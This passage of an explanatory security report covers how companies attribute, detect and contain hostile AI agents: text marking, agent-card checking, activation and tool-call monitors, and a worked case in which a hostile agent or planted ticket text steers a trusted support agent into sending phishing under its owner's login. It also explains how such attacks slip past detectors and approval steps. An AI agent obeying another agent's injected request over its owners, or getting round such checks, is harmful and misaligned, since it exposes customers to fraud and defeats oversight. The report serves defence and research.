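Here xⱼ(a) measures how well token j fits agent a's key, and w is 64. The agent with the highest average is the likely author, and a lasting change in the scores suggests that another agent has taken over.

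Nian and colleagues tested groups of four to six agents running on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens to the correct agent. Two existing marking methods, which the researchers adapted for the task, reached 74% to 84%. Language models guessing from unmarked text were right less than a third of the time. The marks had no significant effect on the model's accuracy on two sets of math problems.

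The researchers also removed the agents' names from records of failed tasks and had a model identify which agent had caused each failure. It was right 21.5% to 24.5% of the time with the marks, depending on the procedure, and at most 4.2% of the time without them. With the names left in and no marks, it was right 35% to 54% of the time, so the marks recovered only some of the lost information.

Editing the text also weakens the mark. Translating it into Chinese and back reduced token accuracy by more than five points, as did replacing a tenth of the segments with unmarked text.

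### Why marks would not identify the attacker's agent

Implicit execution tracing relies on every agent marking its text, which an attacker has no reason to do. The method also does not address deliberate removal or forgery of those marks.

In the support-mailbox case, if the support agent's model wrote the email at the hostile agent's request, the mark would correctly identify the support agent as the writer, but it would not show the investigator who asked for the email. If the hostile agent supplied the finished text, the email would have no mark.

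If every legitimate agent marked its text, an unmarked email could point to a malicious agent, although an employee might also have typed it. The method as described picks the best-scoring agent among those with registered keys, so the auditor would need to set a minimum score for naming an author. Otherwise, the method could attribute the attacker's text to an innocent agent.

A platform that runs the models for all its agents could record which agent made each call. This would identify the hostile agent more directly than marking its text, which the platform could also do without the attacker's cooperation. *TrajMark* (2026) similarly concludes that cryptographically protected logs are preferable to marks when a company has a trusted logger and can preserve its records.

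Other researchers put the mark in an agent's behavior instead of its words. *TRACE* (2026) marks the sequence of decisions in an agent's log, partly to expose resellers who pass off one agent as another. *Is This Your Agent?* (2026) also tries to identify an agent from its recorded steps. These methods could help a developer recognize its own agent, but an attacker's agent would again have no mark unless someone else had added one.

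### How many companies can trace their agents' actions?

In a February 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, 28% of respondents said they could reliably trace agents' actions in all their environments. Another 46% said they could do so only in some environments, 9% said they couldn't do so at all, and 16% were unsure (*The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents*, 2026).

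The survey's 28% figure covers organizations that can trace actions to "a human or system", though it is sometimes reported as the share that can trace them to a "human sponsor". A company that could trace the phishing email only to a shared service account might have answered yes, so the share that can always identify a responsible person could be lower than 28%.

The survey collected 285 online responses from IT and security professionals in September and October 2025. Strata Identity, which sells identity software for people and agents, paid for it and helped write the questions. The Cloud Security Alliance analyzed the answers. Strata has an interest in showing that the problem is common, and the figures are now more than a year old. A later survey, which the Alliance published in March 2026, found that 68% of organizations couldn't clearly distinguish agents' activity from people's (*More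 Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human*, 2026).

Respondents to the 2025 survey judged their own abilities, and nobody tested whether they were right. Some may have been too confident. For example, 45% said they had end-to-end session tracing, but a company could have that and still be unable to tell which of two overlapping requests led to an email.

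## How well can hostile agents be detected?

A company can look for hostile agents before admitting an outside agent, when someone creates or uses an agent's identity, and while agents are working. Some detectors have scored well in experiments, but mostly on test sets where attacks are far more common than they would be in a real company. When attacks are rare, even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms.

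### Checking an agent card before use

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues built SECCARD to check an agent card before the calling agent's model reads it. Its first layer checks the card's format and discards any file that lacks one or more of the eight required fields.

The second layer has two parts. One uses fixed rules to check the card for warning signs such as direct instructions, unsupported claims, hidden characters, suspicious addresses and skills that don't fit the agent's description. Each sign adds to a score. A score of 3 to 7 marks the card as suspicious, and 8 or more marks it as malicious. This part doesn't use a language model, so text in the card can't manipulate it through prompt injection.

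The other part is a language model that judges the card's meaning. It has no tools or memory, so a manipulative card can distort its verdict but can't make it do anything else.

SECCARD doesn't specify how to combine the rules' verdicts with the judge's. The accuracy figures below are for the judge alone. The researchers tried nine language models as the judge, and GPT-5.5 did best overall.

| Test | Cards | Hostile cards GPT-5.5 caught | Benign cards GPT-5.5 flagged | Hostile cards caught, all nine judges |
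|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks inserted into real cards | 600 altered cards and 60 originals | 97.0% | 1.7% | 33.7% to 97.0% |
| Synthetic cards | 260, all hostile | 92.3% | Not measured | 25.8% to 92.3% |
| Real cards found online | 28 untrustworthy and 282 benign | 89.3% | 5.0% | 82.1% to 100% |

Recall is the share of hostile cards caught, and the false-positive rate is the share of benign cards flagged. The 1.7% false-positive rate in the first test is one card out of 60, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 9%. The 5.0% rate from the larger set of real cards is probably a better guide.

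A judge with high recall can still flag too many benign cards to be useful. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 untrustworthy real cards, but it also flagged 45.7% of the benign ones. The judges' performance also varied by type of attack. On synthetic cards with exaggerated claims, GPT-5.5 caught 86%, while two small open models caught 17%.

SECCARD would probably miss a careful copy of the courier's card. The rules might flag an address with lookalike characters, but not an ordinary-looking domain that belongs to someone else. SECCARD also doesn't check how an agent behaves after the company starts using it.

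### How many alarms would be real?

The share of alarms that are real, called precision, depends on how common hostile cards are. If π is the share of cards that are hostile, then:

precision = (π × recall) / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false-positive rate)

Suppose a registry checks 100,000 cards and 100 of them are hostile. At 97.0% recall and a 1.7% false-positive rate, the detector catches 97 hostile cards but also flags about 1,700 benign ones, so about 5% of the cards it flags are hostile. If 1,000 of the cards were hostile, that share would be about 37%.

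| Judge and test | Real alarms if 1 card in 1,000 is hostile | Real alarms if 1 card in 100 is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, attacks inserted into real cards | 5% | 37% |
| GPT-5.5, real cards found online | 2% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, real cards found online | 10% | 54% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite detected 82.1% of the untrustworthy real cards, compared with 89.3% for GPT-5.5, but flagged only 0.7% of the benign ones. When hostile cards are rare, a low false-positive rate improves precision more than a few extra points of recall. The tradeoff is that Gemini missed more attacks, detecting only 68.8% of those inserted into real cards.

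The researchers found 310 cards online, one of which was malicious. This suggests a rate of about 1 in 300, although a single malicious card is a weak basis for an estimate.

False alarms are mainly a problem for registries and for agents that search for new partners on their own. At a 5% false alarm rate, a company that considers 20 outside agents a year would get about one false alarm, which an employee could check by hand.

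### Watching for changes to agent identities

An attacker with the right role can take over a blueprint by adding a credential to it. Datadog advises companies to watch the directory's audit log for this. *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, Graeber's series for the security company Red Canary, examines the same event and points to two others that help in an investigation.

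| Event in the directory log | Attack it may reveal | Legitimate activity that looks the same |
|---|---|---|
| Update application – Certificates and secrets management | An attacker adds a credential to a blueprint | A developer replaces an expiring credential |
| Add app role assignment to service principal | An agent receives a dangerous permission | An administrator sets up a new agent or application |
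| Add delegated permission grant | A victim approves a hostile agent | An employee approves a useful one |

Entra records the credential event the same way for blueprints and ordinary applications. In a company with many applications, a rule that alerts on every such event would mostly flag routine maintenance.

Checking which account made a change can help detect hostile agents. In a test in May 2026, Graeber had an agent add a secret to a blueprint other than its own. Agents should not be able to do this, so an alert for it would produce few false alarms. But the audit log labeled the agent "notAgentic", and a rule that relied on that label would have missed the change. Microsoft's Agent ID was still in preview at the time, and the company may have corrected the label since.

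The sign-in log did identify the account as an agent, but the audit entry had no identifier that led directly to the sign-in, so Graeber had to match the records by time and agent account. Graeber then suggests asking the agent's sponsor or owner what the agent is supposed to do, and checking whether anyone has used the new secret. An investigator should also compare the agent's network address and software with its usual ones, which should vary less than a person's.

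If an attacker adds a credential to a vendor's blueprint, the customer's log doesn't record it, because the credential is in the vendor's tenant. The subsidiary in Datadog's demonstration would therefore have seen nothing at that step. Datadog notes that a customer's sign-in log shows when an outside blueprint has authenticated with a secret, but it doesn't show a secret that an attacker has added but not yet used.

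The logs are more helpful when an agent with its own identity sends an email. In another of Graeber's tests, an agent acting on a user's behalf sent a suspicious email about an invoice to an outside recipient. The mail record named the user and included the identifiers of the agent and its blueprint. However, it listed a Microsoft network address instead of the sender's real one, which Graeber found only in a separate log of requests to Microsoft Graph.

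In a third test, an agent with its own user account posted a suspicious link in Teams. Graeber's investigation started from an employee's report of the message, not from an automatic alarm. Teams showed the employee that the sender was an agent, but the message log didn't record this.

Microsoft also offers companies with an Entra ID P2 license automatic risk detection for agents. It learns each agent's normal activity and looks for access to unfamiliar resources, a jump in sign-ins, or failed attempts to reach something the agent isn't allowed to use. It also flags an agent that signs in for a user whose account may be compromised. Microsoft gives no accuracy figures in its description.

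Microsoft calls all these detections "offline", which in Entra normally means the analysis happens after the sign-in, so they might flag a hostile agent only after it has sent its first emails. In advice published in July 2026, Datadog read the word as a possible sign that the feature wasn't fully running at the time.

Even when these detections are running, they are poorly suited to catching the support-mailbox attack. An agent that sends email every day isn't using an unfamiliar resource when it sends a phishing email. A newly created hostile agent has no past activity to compare against. If the email tool uses the owner's credentials, there is no agent sign-in to examine.

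### Finding a malicious agent in a group

Researchers have also tried to detect malicious agents from their behavior. In a typical experiment, they give several agents a shared task, make some of the agents malicious, and test whether a detector can identify which ones.

Several detectors treat the agents as points in a network and their messages as links between them. *G-Safeguard* (2025) learns from example attacks with the malicious agents labeled. *BlindGuard* (2025) needs only examples of normal exchanges, which a company is more likely to have. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) also examines individual words to show an analyst which parts of a message made an agent look suspicious.

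Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, look inside the model instead. As a language model writes, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, which represent its internal state. Their detector, AcMAS, averages the activations from normal work into a profile, μ. For each new response with activations h, it calculates the distance from that profile:

δ = 1 − (h / ‖h‖) · μ

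AcMAS flags the agent if δ is greater than 0.12. The researchers tested it on five datasets with planted prompts, false tool results and poisoned memories. Up to 40% of the agents were malicious. They ran each test both with all the agents taking turns in fixed rounds and with each agent working whenever it had a task, which is closer to how agents work in a company.

The table gives the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number with a maximum of 1.

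| Detector | What it examines | F1 in fixed rounds | F1 when agents work independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard | Messages and the links between agents | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| BlindGuard | Messages and the links between agents | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| AcMAS | The model's activations | 0.94 | 0.93 |

These averages come from the paper's results table. The network-based detectors' scores varied widely from run to run, so their averages are rough.

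AcMAS is the most accurate of the three, but it requires access to the model's activations. A company generally has that access only if it runs an open model itself, which rules out hosted products such as Copilot Studio. AcMAS also wrongly flagged 4% to 7% of normal cases. At that rate, a company whose agents produce 1,000 normal responses a day would get 40 to 70 false alarms.

The experiments also differ from the support-mailbox attack, because in most of them malicious agents spread wrong information while a group answered questions. In the Connected Agents attack, the support agent does what its owner built it to do, so its activations might look normal. An attacker's agent may do harm without saying anything obviously hostile. *Who's the Mole?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) finds that malicious agents that stayed in their assigned roles could easily evade existing defenses, and proposes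 questioning agents as well as monitoring what they do.

### Detecting a hijacked agent from its tool calls

Other detectors examine the record of an agent's tool calls for signs that an attacker has taken control. Researchers often measure them by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen normal session. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

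*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) compared attack detection with and without access to the content of tool calls. Detectors that used only metadata, such as the tool's name and the length of its response, had an AUROC of about 0.64. When detectors could also use what the agent sent to the tool and what the tool returned, AUROC rose above 0.89, and the best method reached 0.975. A company that records only tool names and times would therefore have little useful data for such a detector.

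All the attacked sessions in Zavrak's main dataset came from one language model, while the normal ones came from eight, so part of the improvement may come from the detector recognizing that model's style. Zavrak did control for overlap between the tasks used in training and testing. Allowing this overlap raised the metadata result from 0.64 to 0.90 without making the detector any better at recognizing new attacks.

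Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) reviewed 11 evaluations of this kind in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*. In test sets that mixed normal sessions with attacks or other anomalies, the attacks and anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples. None of the evaluations varied this share to see how detectors would perform when attacks were rare.

The researchers then tested several detectors themselves. One had an AUROC of 0.879, but when 2% of sessions were attacks, only 7.6% of its alarms were for actual attacks. That share ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%, depending on how many of the harmless sessions were difficult to classify.

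The detectors also failed on unfamiliar data. Abbasi and colleagues trained them on AgentDrift, a collection of artificial sessions involving email, banking and other work, and tested them on recorded sessions from another benchmark, AgentDojo. The detectors' AUROC fell to between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than guessing. One of them had reached 0.996 when trained and tested on AgentDojo. A company should therefore test a detector on its own agents' records before trusting a published score.

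AlignmentCheck, a monitor based on a language model, was less affected by the change because it had not been trained on either collection. It takes the user's request and the agent's actions and checks whether the latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. It reached an AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo. But if 2% of sessions were attacks, only 9.6% of its alarms would indicate real attacks when using an open model and its standard decision rule.

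### Attackers who adapt

Most of these results are for attackers who don't try to avoid the detector. Only one of the 11 evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues reviewed included attackers who adapt, and their own experiments didn't include them either. Xu and colleagues say that defending against attacks that gradually shift a model's activations is an open challenge. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues leave it to future work to study attackers who change their cards over time.

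*AgentShield* (2026) tested its detector against 48 attacks designed to evade it. The detector gives an agent decoy tools that no legitimate task requires, so a call to one suggests that someone has hijacked the agent. In some attacks, the attacker knew only that a defense existed, while in others the attacker knew fully how it worked. The researchers ran each attack three times in each of three languages on each of four models, for 1,728 runs.

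No attack on the commercial models evaded detection, but this result rests on far fewer than 1,728 cases. GPT-5-mini refused every attack, so there were no successful attacks to detect. With GPT-4o-mini, 43 attacks succeeded and the detector caught all of them. With only 43 cases, the true miss rate could still be several percent.

Decoys also work only if the attacker's instructions lead the agent to a tool it has no reason to use. In the Connected Agents attack, the hostile agent tries to make the support agent use its real email tool, so the support agent might never call a decoy.

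### Why an authorized email gives a detector little to use

Suppose a detector examines the support agent's tool calls one at a time. The sales agent requests a delivery notice, and the hostile agent requests a phishing email that looks like one.

| What a detector might check | Delivery notice | Phishing email |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | The email tool | The email tool |
| Login | The support manager's | The support manager's |
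| Recipient | A customer | A customer |
| Wording | A polite message about a parcel | A polite message about a parcel |
| Link | The courier's site | A site the attacker controls |
| Calling agent | The sales agent | The hostile agent |
| Matching order | Yes | Perhaps not |

A detector can't tell the two emails apart by their tool, login, recipient or wording. It might be able to by checking the link and the company's order records, as a mail filter might. The calling agent's identity would be one of the clearest differences, but only if the platform records it.

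AlignmentCheck would have the same difficulty because it compares an agent's actions with the request the agent received. Here the hostile agent requested an email and the support agent sent one, so the action matched the request.

*AIRGuard* (2026) calls the underlying problem authority confusion, in which an agent treats an attacker's suggestion as enough reason to act. An email address can be valid and appear in a document the agent has read, even if the agent has no authority to email it. An instruction can also sound like routine compliance work but require access that the task doesn't need. A detector therefore needs information about what the task permits, which the wording of the request alone doesn't provide.

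Checking where the details of an action came from doesn't fully solve the detection problem. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) tested a guardrail that scores how much an action resembles an attack. The test kept an authorized action the same and changed only whether a needed value came from the user or from a legitimate tool. The action scored higher when the value came from the tool. An unauthorized action still scored higher overall, but on average the harmless change of source raised the score more than the lack of authorization did. Support agents constantly take addresses and order numbers from tools, so a strict threshold would flag much of their normal work.

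Some weaknesses are easier to find before an attack than during one. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) examines MCP servers that approve access once and then let other agents reuse the approval. A monitor that checks only for authorization would miss a later call from a hostile agent. The paper's tool, MCPAuthChecker, looks for places where a server acts on an earlier approval without checking which agent is calling. It doesn't have to distinguish hostile requests from normal ones, but it can't detect whether anyone has exploited the weakness.

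## Which controls stop these attacks, and what do they cost?

A phishing request that looks like an ordinary one is hard to detect, so a company also needs controls that limit who can trigger an email and what it can contain. The table shows how eight such controls affect the four routes to the support mailbox. Its entries are deduced from how the published attacks work and have not been tested in a trial.

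| Control | A hostile agent connects to a trusted one | An attacker steers a trusted agent | An outside agent poses as a legitimate one | An attacker gets an official identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools use the asking user's login | The email tool has no stored login to misuse | The agent can do only what its user may do | The agent can do only what its user may do | The agent has few rights of its own to steal |
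| Connections off by default | The attacker can't add the trusted agent | Planted text can't bring in other agents | No effect | No effect |
| Allow-list of calling agents | The platform refuses the request | No effect if the steered agent is on the list | Unknown callers can't get in | No effect on direct use of the mail service |
| Separate environments | The attacker can't build next to the trusted agent | No effect | No effect | A stolen credential reaches fewer agents |
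| Human approval before sending | A reviewer can stop the email | A reviewer can stop the email | A reviewer can stop the email | No effect, because the attacker bypasses the agent |
| Recipient and volume limits | The attacker reaches fewer people | The attacker reaches fewer people | The attacker reaches fewer people | Helps only if the mail service enforces the limits |
| Administrator-only consent | No effect | No effect | No effect on agent cards | An employee can't approve a hostile blueprint |
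| Signed cards and vetted registries | No effect | No effect | The calling agent rejects a forged card | No effect |

### Running the email tool under the asking user's login

If the company changes the support agent's email tool to use the requester's login, the departing employee can still connect a hostile agent and request a phishing email. But the mail service rejects the email because the employee has no right to use the support mailbox.

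If the employee works in customer support and has that right, the email goes out. But the employee could have sent it by hand, and the mail log lists the employee instead of the support manager.

The control is less effective against prompt injection, because text planted in a ticket could still cause the agent to send email under a support worker's login. It also depends on the platform identifying the user correctly, which ServiceNow's platform failed to do in BodySnatcher.

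The main drawback is that the agent can no longer send email for website visitors or on a schedule. It could prepare drafts for employees to send, but customers would wait longer for replies. The sales agent would also be harder to use, because each salesperson who wanted a delivery notice would need permission to send from the support mailbox. If a large sales team had that permission, an attacker would have many more accounts to steal and use for phishing.

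Zenity Labs recommends never running sensitive tools on the owner's credentials and suggests asking three questions about each tool. Should every current and future user in the environment have it? Should everyone who can reach the agent have it? Is the company confident that an attacker could do no damage with it? If any answer is no, the tool should require the user to sign in. An email tool on a public support agent fails this test. A company that keeps the tool's stored login anyway has to limit who can reach the agent and what it can send.

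### Letting only named agents call the support agent

Now suppose the email tool keeps its stored login, but the support agent accepts requests from only one other agent, the sales agent. The platform blocks the hostile agent's request before the support agent's model reads it. The sales agent can still request delivery notices, and its users don't need rights to the mailbox.

A compromised agent on the list can still get through. An attacker could plant text in a customer record that the sales agent reads, or rewrite the agent's instructions as a co-author. An employee could also ask the sales agent to have a particular email sent. In all three cases the request comes from an approved agent. A better list would also specify what each agent may request, so that the sales agent could trigger a standard notice for an existing order but couldn't supply its own text.

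The list has to use an identity the platform has verified, since an attacker can give an agent any name. Listing a blueprint would admit every agent identity under it.

Microsoft's documentation for Copilot Studio describes a switch that allows or blocks connections, but no list of named callers. ServiceNow's access lists check the user or account behind a request. A company that wants to accept only listed agents may therefore have to enforce the list in its own software, which is easier for agents it builds in code than for those on a hosted platform.

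The list also takes work to maintain. A team with a new agent has to wait for approval, and old entries can stay on the list after they are no longer needed. Microsoft advises companies to have sponsors confirm every 6 to 12 months that each agent is still needed, and companies could review the list at the same time.

The table compares the two versions of the support agent.

| Request | Email tool uses the asking user's login | Email tool keeps its stored login, with an allow-list |
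|---|---|---|
| Phishing through a hostile agent, by an employee without mailbox rights | Blocked | Blocked |
| Phishing through a hostile agent, by an employee with mailbox rights | Sent under the employee's name | Blocked, but the employee can use the mailbox directly |
| Phishing through text planted in the sales agent's records | Sent if the sales agent's user has mailbox rights | Sent |
| Phishing requested directly by a website visitor | Blocked | Sent |
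| Delivery notice ordered through the sales agent | Sent only if the salesperson has mailbox rights | Sent |
| Reply to a website visitor | Blocked | Sent |
| Delivery notice ordered through another team's new agent | Sent only if the user has mailbox rights | Blocked until someone adds the agent |

"Sent" assumes that the support agent's model goes along with the request and that the company has no other controls.

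### Keeping hostile agents away from the support agent

Turning off connections to the support agent stops the attacker from adding it to a hostile agent. Having connections off by default would cause little inconvenience, because owners who wanted to share an agent could turn them on. But the default would protect only agents whose owners never wanted to share them. Once the support manager turns connections on so the sales agent can use the support agent, another builder with the right access can connect to it too.

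A company can also put the support agent in an environment where only the support team can build. The attacker would then have to be on that team or take over a member's account. But Copilot Studio agents can connect only to agents in the same environment, so the sales agent would have to move there too, and its builders would need access. Each team that joins to reuse an agent adds people who can build there, which weakens the separation.

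Microsoft also recommends separate blueprints or credentials for development, testing and production, so that compromising one doesn't expose the others. It suggests labeling agent identities by environment and using Conditional Access, Entra's rules for when an account may sign in, to keep test agents away from production data. Agents can't complete multifactor authentication, so a company using them has to write separate rules for them. These rules wouldn't stop an email tool that signs in as the support manager.

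### Approving or limiting each email

Requiring human approval can stop a phishing email even if every earlier control has failed, as long as the request goes to someone other than the attacker, such as a member of the support team. In BodySnatcher, the platform asked for approval, but the attacker was posing as the administrator who could grant it. Similarly, if the support agent asked the hostile agent's user to approve the email, the attacker would agree.

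Approval also takes time. If the support agent sends 500 emails a day and a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each, the reviews take more than four hours a day. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US standards institute, warns of consent fatigue, in which people who see too many requests approve them without reading. It compares this to attacks in which someone sends login prompts until the victim accepts one. As a partial solution, it mentions "flight plans", in which a person approves a set of actions in advance.

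The company could instead require approval only for unusual emails, such as those that link to unfamiliar sites or go to people with no open support request. The reviewer would have fewer emails to read, but an attacker who made the phishing emails look routine would avoid review.

The company can limit whom the support agent emails without needing a human reviewer. The agent could email only the address on an open support request, and its software could look up that address instead of letting the model choose it. This would stop most phishing through the agent, including attempts by website visitors. But if anyone can open a request with someone else's email address, an attacker can make a victim a permitted recipient. The company should therefore confirm that the address belongs to the person who opened the request.

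The rule would also block some legitimate email, such as messages to a customer who has changed address or to a colleague the customer wants to include. A daily cap on volume would limit a spam run but could delay an outage notice to all customers. The cap wouldn't stop a campaign aimed at a few well-chosen people.

These limits have to be in the email tool or the mail service, because prompt injection might override them if they are only in the agent's instructions. The mail service protects better against a stolen identity, since an attacker with the agent's token can bypass the tool.

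### Admitting outside agents and new identities

Administrator-only consent prevents ordinary employees from approving a hostile blueprint, but it does not help if the attacker deceives an administrator or takes over a blueprint the company already uses. It also makes employees wait for useful agents, and an administrator with a long queue may start approving requests too quickly.

To make takeover harder, Datadog recommends restricting the roles and permissions that let someone add a credential to a blueprint. It also recommends replacing secrets, which can leak through code or configuration files, with certificates or federated credentials. With a federated credential, Entra accepts proof of identity from another system, so the company has no secret to store.

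These measures protect only blueprints in the company's own tenant. According to Datadog, granting permissions to agents from a vendor's blueprint is equivalent to granting them to the vendor's tenant. Datadog suggests asking whether the company can create its own version of the blueprint instead. The company would then control the credential but would have to maintain the blueprint.

If an attack succeeds, disabling a blueprint blocks all its agent identities at once, which Microsoft describes as a rapid kill switch. This also stops every legitimate agent under the blueprint, which is another reason not to put many unrelated agents under one.

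Signed agent cards help only with outside agents, and only if the company already knows which key belongs to the courier. A vetted registry can verify who owns each key on behalf of many companies, but agents can then no longer find and hire unfamiliar partners on their own, and small operators may have trouble getting listed. Vetting has to continue after admission, because an agent or tool can become malicious later, as postmark-mcp did.

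### Tokens that name both the user and the agent

When an agent runs tools under a single login, either the user's or its own, the audit log identifies only one of them. OAuth token exchange can avoid this. The agent presents the user's token and proof of its own identity to an authorization server, which can return a new token that names both the user and the agent. Under the token exchange standard by Jones and colleagues, the token can also list agents that acted earlier in the chain.

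Suppose an employee uses the hostile agent to call the support agent, and each agent must exchange a token. The mail service could receive the following information.

| Part of the token | Value | How the mail service can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The employee | Check that the employee may send from the support mailbox |
| Current actor | The support agent | Check that this agent may send email |
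| Earlier actor | The hostile agent | Record it for an investigation |
| Audience | The mail service | Reject tokens meant for other services |

Under the standard, a service must not use earlier actors to decide whether to allow a request, so the mail service can't refuse the email on the grounds that the hostile agent was one of them. The authorization server could refuse to issue the token, so a company would have to enforce an allow-list for the whole chain there.

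A website visitor with no account also can't be the subject of these tokens. An attacker who steers the agent with planted text still gets a valid token, because the user and the agent are both genuine.

Several newer specifications add to this. Transaction Tokens are meant to carry information about the original authorization through a chain of agents, so that each agent passes on no more authority than it received. Rich Authorization Requests can describe a permission in detail, such as permission to email one customer rather than to send email in general. Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession ties a token to a cryptographic key, so a thief can't use the token without the key. NIST says Transaction Tokens are still developing, as is the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, which lets a company's login system confirm a user's identity to another application.

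No major platform appears to enforce such tokens across a chain of agents. Entra can issue a token that names a user and an agent, and Microsoft recommends this kind of flow for agents that act for a user, but issuing the token doesn't check every earlier agent in the chain. ServiceNow checks each component against the identity the previous one ran under, which may not be the original user's. Surapani and colleagues found few documented deployments that reliably trace every important action to a person, keep it within what that person delegated, and let the person contest it afterwards.

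WorkOS, which sells login software, warns companies with deep chains of agents to "expect to pioneer". Standards groups have not settled some basic questions. At the November 2026 meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, participants discussed whether an OAuth identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running copy of it (Flanagan, 2026, *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*). The answer affects allow-lists, because an approved agent may create a subagent, and the called agent would have to determine whether the approval covers both.

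Flanagan also points out a privacy risk. If every service receives identifiers for the user and the agents, the services could combine their records to learn what the person was trying to do. A courier's agent may need proof that the support agent is allowed to ask about a parcel, but it doesn't need the name of the employee who asked.

### What OWASP recommends

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, released its first list for AI agents on December 9, 2025. OWASP (2025) calls it the 2026 edition, and no newer one appears to have replaced it. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, present the list as a shared vocabulary with mitigations. Six of the ten risks apply most directly to the attacks described here.

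| OWASP risk | Closest example |
|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | A planted ticket changes what an agent does |
| Tool misuse and exploitation | The support agent's email tool sends phishing |
| Identity and privilege abuse | A hostile agent benefits from the owner's credentials |
| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A company installs postmark-mcp |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | A forged agent card redirects a task |
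| Human-agent trust exploitation | A reviewer approves a harmful email because the explanation sounds convincing |

The Connected Agents attack fits identity abuse better than insecure communication. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarizes insecure communication as unauthenticated or unprotected messages between agents. In Zenity Labs' example, the platform correctly delivers the message from one real agent to another, so encrypting or authenticating it wouldn't stop the attack.

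Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that the risks are "not theoretical", but their post gives examples of only six of the ten. The other four include identity abuse and insecure inter-agent communication, which is consistent with the lack of known victims of attacks between agents.

### What NIST recommends

By late 2026, NIST had published advice on agent identity but no finished guide to defending against these attacks. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper open for comment from February 5 to April 2, describes a possible demonstration project. Much of the paper consists of questions, including how to handle delegation and how to limit an agent whose actions are hard to predict.

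The project's proposed scope covers a company's own agents and initially leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, so it wouldn't address forged agent cards. The standards under consideration include OAuth and MCP but not A2A.

The August post recommends that each enterprise agent have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, bound to the person or system operating it. It also recommends short-lived tokens that work only for a particular service and a narrow purpose. By this standard, running an email tool on the support manager's login is credential sharing. On September 15, NIST (2026) finalized separate guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. A second post on agent identity, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed on October 27.

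The concept paper received more than 600 responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the program entry for a talk on November 10. It describes the demonstration project as still planned. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project page of the NIST center responsible, lists the status as "Soliciting Comments". ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which US agencies have had to use in place of "AI" since an executive order of September 29, 2026.)

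NIST is also adapting its general catalogue of security controls to different kinds of AI system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists multi-agent systems as a proposed use case. As of October 20, it offered an outline only for predictive AI.

Products may also lag behind the advice. In March 2026, a group at the OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, told NIST that deployment of the identity systems agents rely on was still maturing. It saw a gap between what people expect of these systems and what companies have put in place.

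### Who is responsible for unsafe defaults?

Microsoft and ServiceNow both treat most of these risks as configuration issues. Their best argument is that only the customer knows which agents should work together. Microsoft can't tell whether a connection from the sales agent is useful or suspicious, and a company that buys a platform for building agents expects them to cooperate. Copilot Studio's other documented defaults are also cautious, and the attack on the support mailbox works only after the owner changes some of them.

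Researchers at Zenity Labs and AppOmni argue that customers often don't know they have a choice about connections in Copilot Studio or about how ServiceNow groups agents into teams. On this view, the vendor in effect decides any setting that customers don't know about.

Vendors have acted on part of this argument. ServiceNow made role masking a required step when setting up agents, and Microsoft stopped giving every blueprint principal the right to create agents. In the same month, however, Microsoft let ordinary users register blueprints by default.

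There is little evidence on how many customers keep the default settings, and Microsoft, Zenity Labs and AppOmni give no figures. NIST found that people often give agents their own credentials because it is convenient, and argues that for consumers the secure option also has to be the easy one. This supports the researchers' view of how people behave, but it doesn't measure how customers use these settings.

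Microsoft has the stronger case on owner's credentials, at least for tools that use the user's login by default, because the builder has to choose the riskier option and sees a warning. The researchers have the stronger case on connections. Turning them off for new agents would add one step for owners who want to share an agent, while leaving them on exposes owners who get no benefit from the feature. Microsoft could test this by publishing the share of agents that accept connections and the share that another agent has ever called. If far more agents accept connections than have ever been called, the default exposes many agents whose owners don't use the feature.
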